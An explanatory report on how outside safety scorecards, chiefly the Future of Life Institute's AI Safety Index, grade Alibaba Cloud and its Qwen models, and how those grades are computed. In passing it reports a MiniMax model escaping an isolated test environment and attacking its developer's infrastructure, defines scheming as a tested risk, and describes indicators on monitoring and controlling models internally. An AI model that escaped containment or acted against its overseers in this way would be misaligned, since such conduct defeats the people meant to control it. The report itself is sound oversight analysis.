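# How outside safety scorecards rate Alibaba Cloud

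## Alibaba Cloud and the organisations that rate it

Alibaba Cloud is the cloud-computing business of Alibaba Group, the Chinese internet company. It develops Qwen, a large family of AI models that write text and code, interpret images and carry out tasks on a computer. Alibaba releases many Qwen models with open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, without Alibaba's filters and monitoring. It does not release the largest models, but sells access to them through its own services. How safe Qwen is therefore depends at least partly on whether it runs behind Alibaba's service or on someone else's computer.

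Several outside organisations publish safety scorecards, each comparing AI developers on a single set of criteria, and Alibaba usually ranks near the bottom. The latest edition of the best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), gave Alibaba a D-. Its score of 0.87, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), placed it sixth of nine companies.

How useful a safety score is depends first on what the rater assessed. "Safety" on these scorecards can mean what a company does, what it discloses, what it has promised in writing, or how its models behave in tests. A developer can do well on one and badly on another.

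### What the scorecards measure

Company practice is what most people have in mind when they ask whether a developer is careful. Does it test its models for serious dangers before release? Does it let outsiders test them too, and can employees safely report a problem? Two kinds of test come up constantly here:

- A **dangerous-capability evaluation** tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. For example, evaluators set the model a series of hacking exercises on practice systems and count how many it solves.
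- An **uplift trial** measures how much a model improves people's ability to do something harmful. For example, researchers ask two groups of novices to plan a hazardous laboratory procedure, one group with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare the plans.

The uplift trial tests more directly whether a model would help an attacker, since a model can score well on an exam and still be of little use to one. It is also slower and more expensive because it needs human volunteers. Companies' safety practices are generally hard to rate because outsiders mostly cannot see them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that, because companies control what they reveal, it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work.

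Disclosure is much easier to check, because it only requires seeing whether a document has been published. The central document is the **system card**, which is published with a model and reports how the developer tested it and what the tests found. Anthropic, for example, publishes one with its new Claude models. Chinese developers publish little of this kind. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and only nine of those results were out by launch day. These figures cover only published results, and the companies may have run other tests that they kept private.

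Some disclosure scorecards cover much more than safety. In its *Alibaba Transparency Report*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) gave Alibaba a point for disclosing how much data the company used to train Qwen 3, but none for web crawling, on which the researchers found no information. Both are reasonable things to want to know about a model, but neither bears much on whether it would help someone make a weapon.

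A third group of raters looks at companies' **safety frameworks**, which are published policies on which risks a company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. Typically, if a model reaches a certain level of ability at, say, cyberattacks, the policy requires certain protections to be in place before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy, and Alibaba is not among them.

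A framework is a text, so its raters can assess its exact wording. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". They acknowledge that the method has a weakness, because a company can break its word. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (similar to a system card) after committing to share its evaluation results.

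Raters can also test how models behave by sending them requests and recording the responses, which needs no cooperation from the developer. For a company that publishes little, this may be the best evidence available. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched a safety index of this kind on 1 December 2026. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come top. The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally, without any additional system to screen out dangerous requests. Testing a downloaded Qwen model this way shows what anyone who downloads it could do with it, but may understate the protections around the version that Alibaba hosts.

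The choice of measure can change how companies rank. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%. AI Lab Watch, which rates company practice more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to having graded only the commitments in the frameworks, where Meta's were more explicit, while other raters also considered things like research output and model cards.

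### Who the raters are

The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially those from AI. Donations fund it, and by far the largest was cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars, given in 2021 by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Its AI Safety Index comes out twice a year and combines all four kinds of measurement. The Institute's staff choose the indicators, which are individual practices or results, and gather evidence on each. A panel of outside experts gives the grades.

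The Future of Life Institute is also a campaigning organisation, and its home page lists the Index among its recent projects next to a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". One indicator in the Index is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey, which Alibaba did not. A sceptic could reasonably object to both, but they are two of the ten indicators in one of the Index's six domains, so they cannot explain much of a D-.

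The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project run from Stanford since 2023, measures only disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and uses the results to argue for stronger government intervention where companies don't disclose information. Kevin Klyman, a member of the team, took a job in October 2025 at Google, which the Index scores. The paper discloses this and says the scores were final before he moved.

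SaferAI is a small nonprofit that rates safety frameworks and depends on grants and donations. In an earlier appeal on the funding platform Manifund, it planned to spend the next $300,000 on researchers, advisers and a salary for its founder, Siméon Campos, who until then had lived on other grants. Campos also works as a technical expert with international and European standards bodies, according to the OECD's profile, *Siméon Campos*.

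SaferAI's staff derived their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and no AI company comes close to meeting that standard. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. SaferAI has a potential conflict of interest because it helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework and then ranked that framework third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether the scoring favoured G42.

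Alibaba does not appear in SaferAI's paper because it had no published framework to grade, so the missing rating is not a score of zero. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of developers promised to publish frameworks, but Alibaba neither signed that promise nor published a framework independently. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. That same month, the Future of Life Institute reported that Alibaba still had no published framework, based on evidence gathered up to 3 June.

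Concordia AI, the only Chinese organisation of the four, is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models, including Qwen, from 15 leading developers in China and abroad. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Concordia measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and combines the two into a risk index.

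Three of the four organisations rate Alibaba or its models, but their ratings are less independent of each other than they look. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence to grade safety frameworks, although the Institute's own panel does the scoring. Its tests for current harms include two benchmarks from the same Stanford centre that produces the Transparency Index. Alibaba's lack of a safety framework keeps it off SaferAI's list and also lowers its marks from the Institute, so these two results reflect the same fact.

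### When they began to cover Alibaba

Outside ratings of Alibaba are new. The main dates are these:

- **October 2023:** Stanford's team publishes the first Transparency Index, without Alibaba.
- **November 2024:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its first Index. It grades six companies, including one from China, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).
- **July 2025:** The second edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), adds DeepSeek. Both Chinese companies get an F, and Alibaba is still absent.
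- **Late 2025:** Concordia AI launches its monitoring platform, with Qwen among the model families it tracks.
- **2 December 2025:** Alibaba gets its first grade from the Institute, which Cumming (2025), in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, announced that day. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives it a D-, with a score of 0.98, last of eight.
- **December 2025:** Stanford's team scores Alibaba for the first time. Alibaba had submitted no report on itself, so the team wrote one about Qwen 3, as Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* places it in the bottom half.
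- **July 2026:** The Institute grades Alibaba a second time, again with a D-. This was still the latest edition in early December 2026.

Alibaba's record consists of only two grades, and they show that a change in rank can be misleading. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Alibaba rose from last place to sixth while its score fell from 0.98 to 0.87. It climbed because other companies did worse. xAI dropped from 1.17 to 0.65, DeepSeek dropped from 1.02 to 0.47, and Mistral, a French company, entered at 0.33.

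The Future of Life Institute chooses companies mainly for the capability of their models, using the Arena leaderboard, and includes at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Alibaba's rank of sixth out of nine is therefore relative to some of the world's strongest developers. How it compares with the many smaller companies that nobody grades is unknown.

| Rater | What it measures | Alibaba's latest result |
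|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Company practice, together with disclosure, safety frameworks and model behaviour | D- (0.87 out of 4.3), sixth of nine, July 2026 |
| Stanford CRFM | Disclosure | Bottom half of 13 companies, December 2025 |
| Concordia AI | Model behaviour: dangerous capabilities and safeguards | In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Qwen's risk index rose early and then fell for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
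| SaferAI | Quality of published safety frameworks | Not in the 2025 ratings: Stelling and colleagues had no Alibaba framework to grade |

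## How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel give each company a letter grade for each area of safety they judge. The Institute converts the letters to numbers, averages them within each area, and then averages the areas to get the overall grade, which is a D- for Alibaba.

### Choosing the companies

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute chose nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. It started from the 11 April ranking on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It also considered regional balance and whether each company was still investing in cutting-edge models.

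Starting from a public leaderboard lets outsiders check the rankings, and the Institute links to an archived copy. Arena also supplied historical data, which showed whether a company had stayed near the top or ranked there only briefly. Selecting on capability makes sense if the main worry is severe harm, since a weak model gives an attacker little help.

The Future of Life Institute sometimes includes companies without a model in the top ten. It kept DeepSeek, which had no top-ten model in April, for one more edition because of the company's continued investment in research. It had done the same for Meta in December 2025. Alibaba qualified that December on its ranking alone, with a model in the top ten on 8 October.

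Much of the evidence concerns each company's **flagship model**, its most capable current model. Alibaba's was Qwen3-Max in December. In July it was Qwen 3.5 Max for most purposes, but the safety tests used the newer Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. Alibaba does not let people download Qwen 3.5 Max, so the grade depends less on the open-weight Qwen models that many people run.

### 37 indicators in six domains

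The Institute groups its indicators into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers what the company did to test its flagship model for serious dangers, and whether it let outsiders run tests or check its results.
- Current harms (9) covers how the model scores on outside safety tests, along with watermarking, user privacy, safety incidents, military work and whether users can strip out the model's safeguards by training it further.
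- Safety frameworks (4) covers how well the company's published framework identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is responsible for them.
- Existential safety (4) covers whether the company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and whether it does or supports research on the problem.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and whether employees can safely report problems.
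- Information sharing (10) covers what the company publishes about how its models should behave, which voluntary agreements it has joined, how it reports incidents and what position it takes on regulation.

Most of what the index grades overlaps with existing rules and voluntary codes, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Existential safety is the exception. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address a company's strategy for existential risk, and says it included the domain because planning for such risks has become urgent. That choice affects the results quite a lot because each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, and six of the nine companies, including Alibaba, got an F for existential safety in July.

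Because the domains have equal weight but contain different numbers of indicators, individual indicators differ in weight. If a reviewer treated all indicators within a domain as equally important, each of the four on safety frameworks would be worth 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing would be worth 1/60.

The July edition kept all 35 indicators from December and added two, on major safety incidents and military use, both under current harms. A stable list makes editions easier to compare. The December edition had made larger changes. The Future of Life Institute dropped two sets of robustness tests, one by the UK's AI Safety Institute and one by the technology company Cisco, because it could not repeat them on newer models. It replaced them with a collection of tests from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which ran them on the latest models.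 It also added three indicators about voluntary agreements and public statements.

### Gathering the evidence

Future of Life Institute staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026. Most of it was public: system cards, research papers, company policies, blog posts, interviews with company leaders, and scores on outside safety tests. The staff preferred companies' own documents to news reports, but used investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed. The institute says it applied the same search procedure and standards of evidence to every company.

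The Institute relies on public documents, which readers can look up. But it cannot verify most of what companies say about themselves, so it has to assume official reports are truthful. Evidence in this field also goes out of date quickly. By early December 2026, the July grade was based on information at least six months old, and anything Alibaba had done since then would not be counted until the next edition.

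To fill some of the gaps, the Institute emailed each company a 35-question survey on 20 April. Many of the questions were about whistleblowing policies. Others covered outside testing before release, the company's internal use of new models, and its safety teams. For this edition, the Institute added wording about financial and other ties between a company and the outsiders who test its models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Alibaba had not answered the December survey either.

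A company's reply to the survey can give reviewers information they would otherwise lack. For example, part of what they read about outside testing of Anthropic's flagship model came from Anthropic's survey answers. A reply can also confirm a shortcoming. Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, while Alibaba's entry for the same indicator reads "No public mention." Both companies got an F for risk assessment.

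### What the reviewers read

The staff arrange the evidence in grading sheets, one for each domain. For every indicator, the sheet has a definition, a short explanation of why the indicator matters, and a table with a column for each company. Where relevant, it also lists requirements from the EU code and American state laws. Each sheet includes a summary of Chinese regulation so that reviewers do not judge Chinese companies only by Western disclosure practices.

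The tables contain descriptions and test results, which the staff do not turn into points. For instance, according to the entry on uplift trials, Anthropic ran none on its flagship, Claude Opus 4.7, but had run them on the earlier Opus 4.6. Each reviewer has to decide how much credit the earlier trials deserve.

The Institute publishes the sheets in full, which is probably the procedure's greatest strength. A reader who thinks Alibaba deserved better than an F for risk assessment can read the same table the reviewers read and look for something they missed.

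### Seven reviewers

Seven people graded the companies in July, all of them Future of Life Institute volunteers:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook
- Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison
- David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal
- Tegan Maharaj, who researches responsible AI development at HEC Montréal, a business school
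- Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative
- Sneha Revanur, who founded and runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation
- Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University of China who also heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance

The Institute says it chose the panelists for their expertise and because they had no conflicts of interest. They cover the technical and policy sides, and Zeng has worked in China, where three of the nine companies are based. The panel for the December edition had eight members. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left after that edition, and Trager joined.

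Reviewers read a domain's sheet and give each company one letter grade for the whole domain, with an optional comment. They do not score the 37 indicators individually. The Institute sets no weights within a domain, so on governance, one reviewer might care most about whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy, and another about how it has treated employees who complained.

The argument for letting reviewers decide how to weight the indicators is that some matter much more than others, and experts should be better than a fixed formula at telling which. This approach also prevents a company from raising its grade just by collecting easy points. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it makes grading somewhat less consistent between reviewers.

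The Future of Life Institute assigns domains to reviewers by expertise, so a machine learning specialist need not judge a company's legal structure. As a result, fewer than seven reviewers may grade a given domain. In December the Institute required at least three grades before it calculated a domain score. Its July description of the method includes no minimum.

### What the letters mean

Each grading sheet has a scale from A to F, and reviewers can add a plus or minus. For risk assessment, an A requires "Comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations", independent review, and no potential for serious harm. A C means "Partial assessments" with little outside input. A D means "Fragmented assessments; weak validity and elicitation; no external review", where elicitation refers to testers' efforts to bring out everything a model can do. An F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled".

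These standards are absolute, so reviewers do not grade on a curve. All nine companies could get an A if they all tested their models extremely well, and Alibaba's D- would stand even if every other company were worse. The best overall grade in the last three editions was a C+.

The grading scale combines how well a company tests its models with how well it controls serious harms. A company that published nothing about its testing, but whose model happened to be harmless, would not clearly match any grade, so reviewers would have to decide for themselves how to grade it.

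### From letters to a score

Every letter has a number, its **grade-point score**, taken from the system that American schools use. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and a C 2.0. Alibaba's grades are mostly at the lower end, where a C- is worth 1.7, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. The calculation has two steps:

1. The domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades for that domain.
2. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

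If three reviewers grade a company on current harms and two give it a D+ and one a C-, its domain score is (1.3 + 1.3 + 1.7) / 3 = 1.43. Alibaba received the same score for current harms in December, but the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so its reviewers may have given a different combination of grades.

Alibaba's full results in the two editions are below. The numbers in brackets are the domain scores the Future of Life Institute reported for December.

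| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D (1.00) | F |
| Current harms | D+ (1.43) | C- |
| Safety frameworks | F (0.55) | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | D- |
| Information sharing | D+ | D |
| **Overall grade** | **D-** | **D-** |
| **Overall score** | **0.98** | **0.87** |
| **Rank** | **Last of eight** | **Sixth of nine** |

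Alibaba's overall score fell by 0.11, about what a company would lose if every reviewer in one domain lowered its grade from a D- to an F. Its grades fell in three domains and rose in two. Some of these changes may not result from anything Alibaba did, because the review panel had changed and the current harms domain had two new indicators.

### What the letters hide

Averaging Alibaba's six letter grades from July does not reproduce its published score of 0.87. The letters are worth 0, 1.7, 0.7, 0, 0.7 and 1.0, which average 0.68.

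The likely explanation is that the Institute rounds letters down. A domain gets a letter only once its average reaches that letter's number, so a D- covers averages from 0.7 to just under 1.0, and an F covers anything below 0.7. The overall score would then come from the exact domain averages. The Institute does not say this explicitly, although it does call the numbers "grade boundaries".

This rule fits all 24 pairs of letter and score in the overall grades from July 2026, December 2025 and the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 edition. It also fits all 24 pairs in the December domain scores for risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. Rounding to the nearest letter does not work, because it would give Anthropic's 2.66 in July a B- instead of a C+, and Alibaba's 0.87 a D.

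OpenAI's grade is the one apparent exception. The text of the July report lists a C+ for its score of 2.28, but the table lists a C. The score is also a C under the rule, because a C+ starts at 2.3, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C.

If the rule is right, Alibaba's six letter grades in July could correspond to any overall score from 0.68 to just under 1.12. The other companies' letter grades also understate their scores. All nine scored higher than the average of their letter grades, by 0.06 (Google DeepMind) to 0.31 (Z.ai).

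An F is the least precise grade because it covers the widest range of scores. Alibaba's F for safety frameworks in December was a 0.55, well above zero. When the grade rose to a D- in July, the score rose by between 0.15 and 0.45 points, less than the 0.7 points implied by the letter grades. The drop from a D to an F for risk assessment could have been between just over 0.3 points and a full point.

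The letter grades can be misleading. In July, Z.ai scored 0.88 overall and Alibaba 0.87, even though Alibaba had the higher letter in governance (a D- to Z.ai's F) and the two companies had the same letter in the other five domains. Z.ai must have scored higher than Alibaba within some of the bands they shared.

The same problem affects the overall grades. In December Alibaba scored 0.98 and DeepSeek scored 1.02, but Alibaba got a D- and DeepSeek got a D because the boundary is 1.0. Anthropic and OpenAI were 0.36 apart in that edition and both got a C+. Between December and July, OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C when its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, while Alibaba's score fell much further and its letter did not change.

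The numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades, but their second decimal place suggests more precision than a small panel can provide. If one of three reviewers gives a company a D instead of an F in one domain, its overall score rises by about 0.06 (one grade point divided by three reviewers and six domains). That is more than the gap between Alibaba and DeepSeek in December. Alibaba could have ranked above Z.ai in July if one of three reviewers had given it a D instead of a D- in a single domain.

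## Alibaba's grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety

In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, Alibaba got an F for risk assessment, a D- for safety frameworks and an F for existential safety. These three areas make up half of a company's overall score, so most of Alibaba's 0.87 came from the other half.

The reviewers gave these grades largely because they had so little to read. A missing document can mean that Alibaba did not do the work, or that it did it and kept it private. The difference matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to trust Qwen, but the Index's reviewers usually cannot tell which is true.

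### Risk assessment: from a D to an F

For this domain, the Future of Life Institute counts only tests a company has already run on its flagship model, not promises of future ones. Its grading sheet has separate entries for five kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming (a model secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and manipulation of people. Alibaba's entry is "Not Mentioned" for all five. The rest of Alibaba's column is also nearly empty, as a comparison with OpenAI shows.

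| Indicator | Alibaba (Qwen 3.5 Max) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | "Not Mentioned" | Tests for four of the five risks, but not manipulation |
| Elicitation | "Not Mentioned" | Gave the model tools and repeated attempts, and gave outside testers versions that refuse less |
| Uplift trials | "Not Mentioned" | "Not Mentioned" |
| Independent review of the company's evaluations | "Not Mentioned" | "Not Mentioned" |
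| Outside testing before release | "No public mention" | Five named organisations, including US and UK government institutes |
| Bug bounty for unsafe model behaviour | No public programme found | $25,000 for the first prompt to defeat the safeguards on all five of its biology questions |

None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its evaluations or ran an uplift trial on its flagship model, so the gap between Alibaba and the leaders comes from the other four indicators. The closest thing to an uplift trial in Google DeepMind's column is an earlier experiment by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices doing laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet.

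OpenAI's cyberattack tests are a good example of what a company can publish. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 hacking tools and tested it on several kinds of task, including puzzles from contests that security professionals enter, 15 simulated networks to break into from start to finish, and an open-ended search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. The puzzles had become too easy to be informative. But GPT-5.5 could not produce a complete working attack on the well-defended software by itself, so OpenAI rated its cyber capability "High" rather than "Critical", the top level.

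Readers can dispute that conclusion because OpenAI published what it tested and the reasoning behind its decision, but Alibaba has not published the equivalent for Qwen 3.5 Max.

Elicitation matters because a model that refuses a tester's request for help with a weapon may still be capable of providing it. For this reason, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all report testing versions with fewer refusals. Elicitation is especially important for a company like Alibaba that also releases open-weight models, because people who download one can train it to stop refusing.

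Even OpenAI and Anthropic got only a C+. One reviewer thought the companies' definition of dangerous capabilities was too narrow, and others objected that outside testing was not really independent. OpenAI offers to pay its outside testers, though some decline, and must approve what they publish about the period before release. It also told the Institute that outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company.

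Avoiding an F takes much less. xAI got a D- for a model card on Grok 4.1 that reported a few tests of biological knowledge, two sets of cyberattack tests, and measures of deception and flattery. The card didn't cover automated AI research or specify any outside testing. xAI's bug bounty also excludes unsafe model behaviour. One reviewer said the assessment had "gaping holes". But xAI had at least published an assessment, whereas the Future of Life Institute found that companies such as Alibaba offered "little to no substance to assess".

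Publishing a lot does not guarantee a good grade either. Meta reported detailed tests of its Muse Spark model for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for loss of control, and its outside testers finished before broad internal use began. Meta still received only a D+. The Institute's summary names only one omission, manipulation, which is also missing from OpenAI's entry.

If Alibaba had published enough to earn the lowest C+ (2.3), its overall score would have risen by roughly 0.27–0.38 points, from a D- to a D.

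### What "Not Mentioned" can show

"Not Mentioned" means that the Institute's staff found no test results in Alibaba's publications. Alibaba may have run no tests, run some and kept the results private, or published something that the staff missed. Likewise, the bug bounty entry means only that a search found no public programme.

The sheet is more informative about Z.ai, whose answer to the Future of Life Institute's survey shows that it did not commission any outside testing. Alibaba could have clarified its own record in the same way, but it answered none of the survey's six questions on outside testing, three on internal use of new models, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams.

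It is reasonable to keep some results private, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon might help someone build one. That risk justifies withholding details, but not hiding that a test took place. Anthropic could report, without explaining how to make a weapon, that nine biology experts and two chemistry experts had probed Claude Opus 4.7, and that the model was good at pulling together published research but weak at anything requiring a new approach.

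A company may also have worse reasons not to publish. The Institute points out that developers control both the tests and what the public hears about them, so they have an incentive to hide alarming results or choose easy tests. A company with reassuring results would usually want people to know, so Alibaba's silence is some evidence against it. The evidence isn't strong, because a company under little pressure to publish may not bother even when its results are good. According to the Institute's summary of Chinese rules, no binding national regulation explicitly covers these risks.

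Alibaba's Chinese competitors also usually disclose nothing about safety. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the 857 Chinese models it reviewed, according to China Economic Review.

Being a Chinese company does not rule out publishing bad news about a model, though. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, describes a frank disclosure by MiniMax, another Chinese developer. MiniMax said its M4 model had shown that it could break some published cryptographic schemes, escape from an isolated test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. In response, MiniMax strengthened its internal defences and restricted some capabilities in the public version.

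Alibaba shows some sign of working on these dangers. When it launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026, after the Index's cut-off, it said it had removed training data aimed at improving attack skills while keeping data for defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

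These are sensible attempts to reduce the risk, but they don't measure it. Removing attack data might make a model much worse at hacking, or it might make little difference if the model can apply what it learned from defensive work. Someone would have to test the model to find out. The announcement also concerns a newer model, so it cannot show what Alibaba did before releasing Qwen 3.5 Max.

The F therefore means that Alibaba has given the public no assurance about the model's most dangerous abilities. It does not show that Qwen 3.5 Max is more dangerous than a model with a C+. Thorough testing can reveal dangers, and Meta got the better grade partly by reporting that Muse Spark, without its protections, met the company's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats.

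### Why the grade fell

Alibaba's drop from a D to an F probably doesn't mean that its testing got worse, because it was already missing the basics when it got the D. In December, the Future of Life Institute was urging it to publish a risk-assessment process, "including system cards and basic model evaluations".

Other companies dropped too. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, six got a lower grade for risk assessment in July:

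| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ |
| Z.ai | D+ | F |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |
| Alibaba | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |

The six indicators did not change between editions, but the panel did. It is unlikely that six companies all became worse at testing within eight months. Tougher grading is a simpler explanation for at least part of the fall. The new panel may have been stricter, or the reviewers may have expected more as models became more capable.

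The Chinese companies may also have lost some credit they had received in December. The Institute wrote that reviewers had commended practices required by Chinese regulation, and it mentioned voluntary national standards for managing AI risks. If some reviewers counted those standards towards risk assessment in December but wanted published test results in July, the grades would fall without any change at the companies. This is only a guess, because the Institute's July summary gives no reason for Alibaba's fall.

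Alibaba's flagship had also changed, from Qwen3-Max to Qwen 3.5 Max. Alibaba released a more advanced model but still published no tests of the kind the reviewers wanted. It is fair to criticize this as a failure to improve, but it is not a decline.

### Safety frameworks: from an F to a D-

The next domain is about written policy. Its four indicators come from SaferAI and follow the steps of managing a risk:

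- **Risk identification** covers how the company looks for dangers, for example by reviewing research, having people attack the model and working out how someone could use it to cause harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers whether the company turns a general aim, such as avoiding catastrophe, into thresholds that it can measure and that trigger a specific response.
- **Risk treatment** covers the protections themselves, how the company shows that they are good enough, and whether it keeps monitoring the model.
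- **Risk governance** covers who is responsible for each risk, who checks their work and what the company tells the public.

Anthropic, which got the highest grade in this domain (a B-), shows how the steps fit together. Its framework has a threshold for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7, it found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed that threshold. It decided the model needed protections at least as strong as ASL-3, one of the framework's security levels. Without a threshold set in advance, a company in that position could simply decide the results looked fine.

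The reviewers praised Anthropic's definitions, thresholds and risk tiers, and its appointment of an officer responsible for the policy. But they marked it down for weakening its commitment to pause on its own if a model became too dangerous. It now only considers a pause, depending on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute reports similar retreats at Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

Alibaba has not published a safety framework. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not published one either when the Institute gathered its evidence, so the reviewers could not assess the four companies' thresholds or protections. They gave a little credit for two other things.

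The first was signing voluntary commitments. For Alibaba, this means the **CAICT commitments**, AI safety pledges published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. A signature shows that Alibaba has publicly accepted some general principles, but not when it would hold back a model or who would decide. One reviewer dismissed the commitments these four companies had signed as "generic and used only as a reference".

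Reviewers also slightly raised the grades of Alibaba and Z.ai for having dedicated safety teams. This probably explains why those two got a D- while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, since all four received credit for signing commitments.

The Future of Life Institute also lists a "two-layered safety strategy" among Alibaba's progress highlights. The layers are a team that works on the Qwen models and Alibaba's security team. The Institute's summary does not describe what each team does, how many people it has or whether it can delay a release. These details matter because a security team that mainly protects Alibaba's own services, for example, would do little for someone running a downloaded Qwen model.

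This is one of the few places where the Index records something Alibaba does rather than something it lacks. Alibaba still had no framework, so this is probably why its grade rose from an F to a D-. The improvement may be small, because its F in December was a 0.55 and a D- starts at 0.7.

Companies with a weak safety framework score only slightly higher than those with none. xAI has published a framework, and the reviewers found some useful thresholds and threat analysis in it. But it doesn't say who has the authority to decide what happens when a model crosses a threshold, so one reviewer called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI got a D, one step above Alibaba. The low grade seems reasonable, since a threshold that nobody has to act on provides little protection.

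Alibaba may well have internal rules about when to release a model, since most large companies have some kind of approval process, and the grade does not prove otherwise. But secrecy is a more serious problem for a safety framework than for testing. A private test can still lead a company to fix a dangerous model, and a private framework can still guide staff, but outsiders cannot judge whether the framework's thresholds are reasonable or tell whether the company ignores or quietly changes them. Part of the point of a framework is to let people hold the company to it, so not publishing one is a real shortcoming even if Alibaba has a good internal policy.

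DeepSeek has since moved ahead of Alibaba on this. Ma reports that DeepSeek published a policy at the start of December 2026 on how it will assess and reduce serious risks, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The July Index had given DeepSeek an F for having no framework. Reviewers have not yet graded the new policy, and its value will depend on its wording.

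### Existential safety: an F both times

This domain asks whether a company is prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The Future of Life Institute uses four indicators:

- **Existential safety strategy:** Has the company published a credible and detailed plan for keeping such systems under control?
- **Internal monitoring and control:** When the company's own staff use its models, does it have ways to detect and stop a model that acts against their intentions?
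- **Technical safety research:** Does the company publish research that could help prevent extreme harm?
- **Support for outside research:** Does it help independent safety researchers with money, mentoring, collaboration or access to its models?

Alibaba got an F in both editions. The reviewers' comments about it are brief, and most also apply to other companies. They found "little evidence of engagement with existential safety concerns" or "little credible strategy" at Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai.

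The Institute's recommendations are no more specific. It advises Alibaba to do its own safety research and not just defer to regulators, and says that relying entirely on government guidance amounts to "complete passivity". It gave DeepSeek and Z.ai the same advice, word for word. This may be good advice for all three, but it doesn't show what Alibaba in particular has or has not done.

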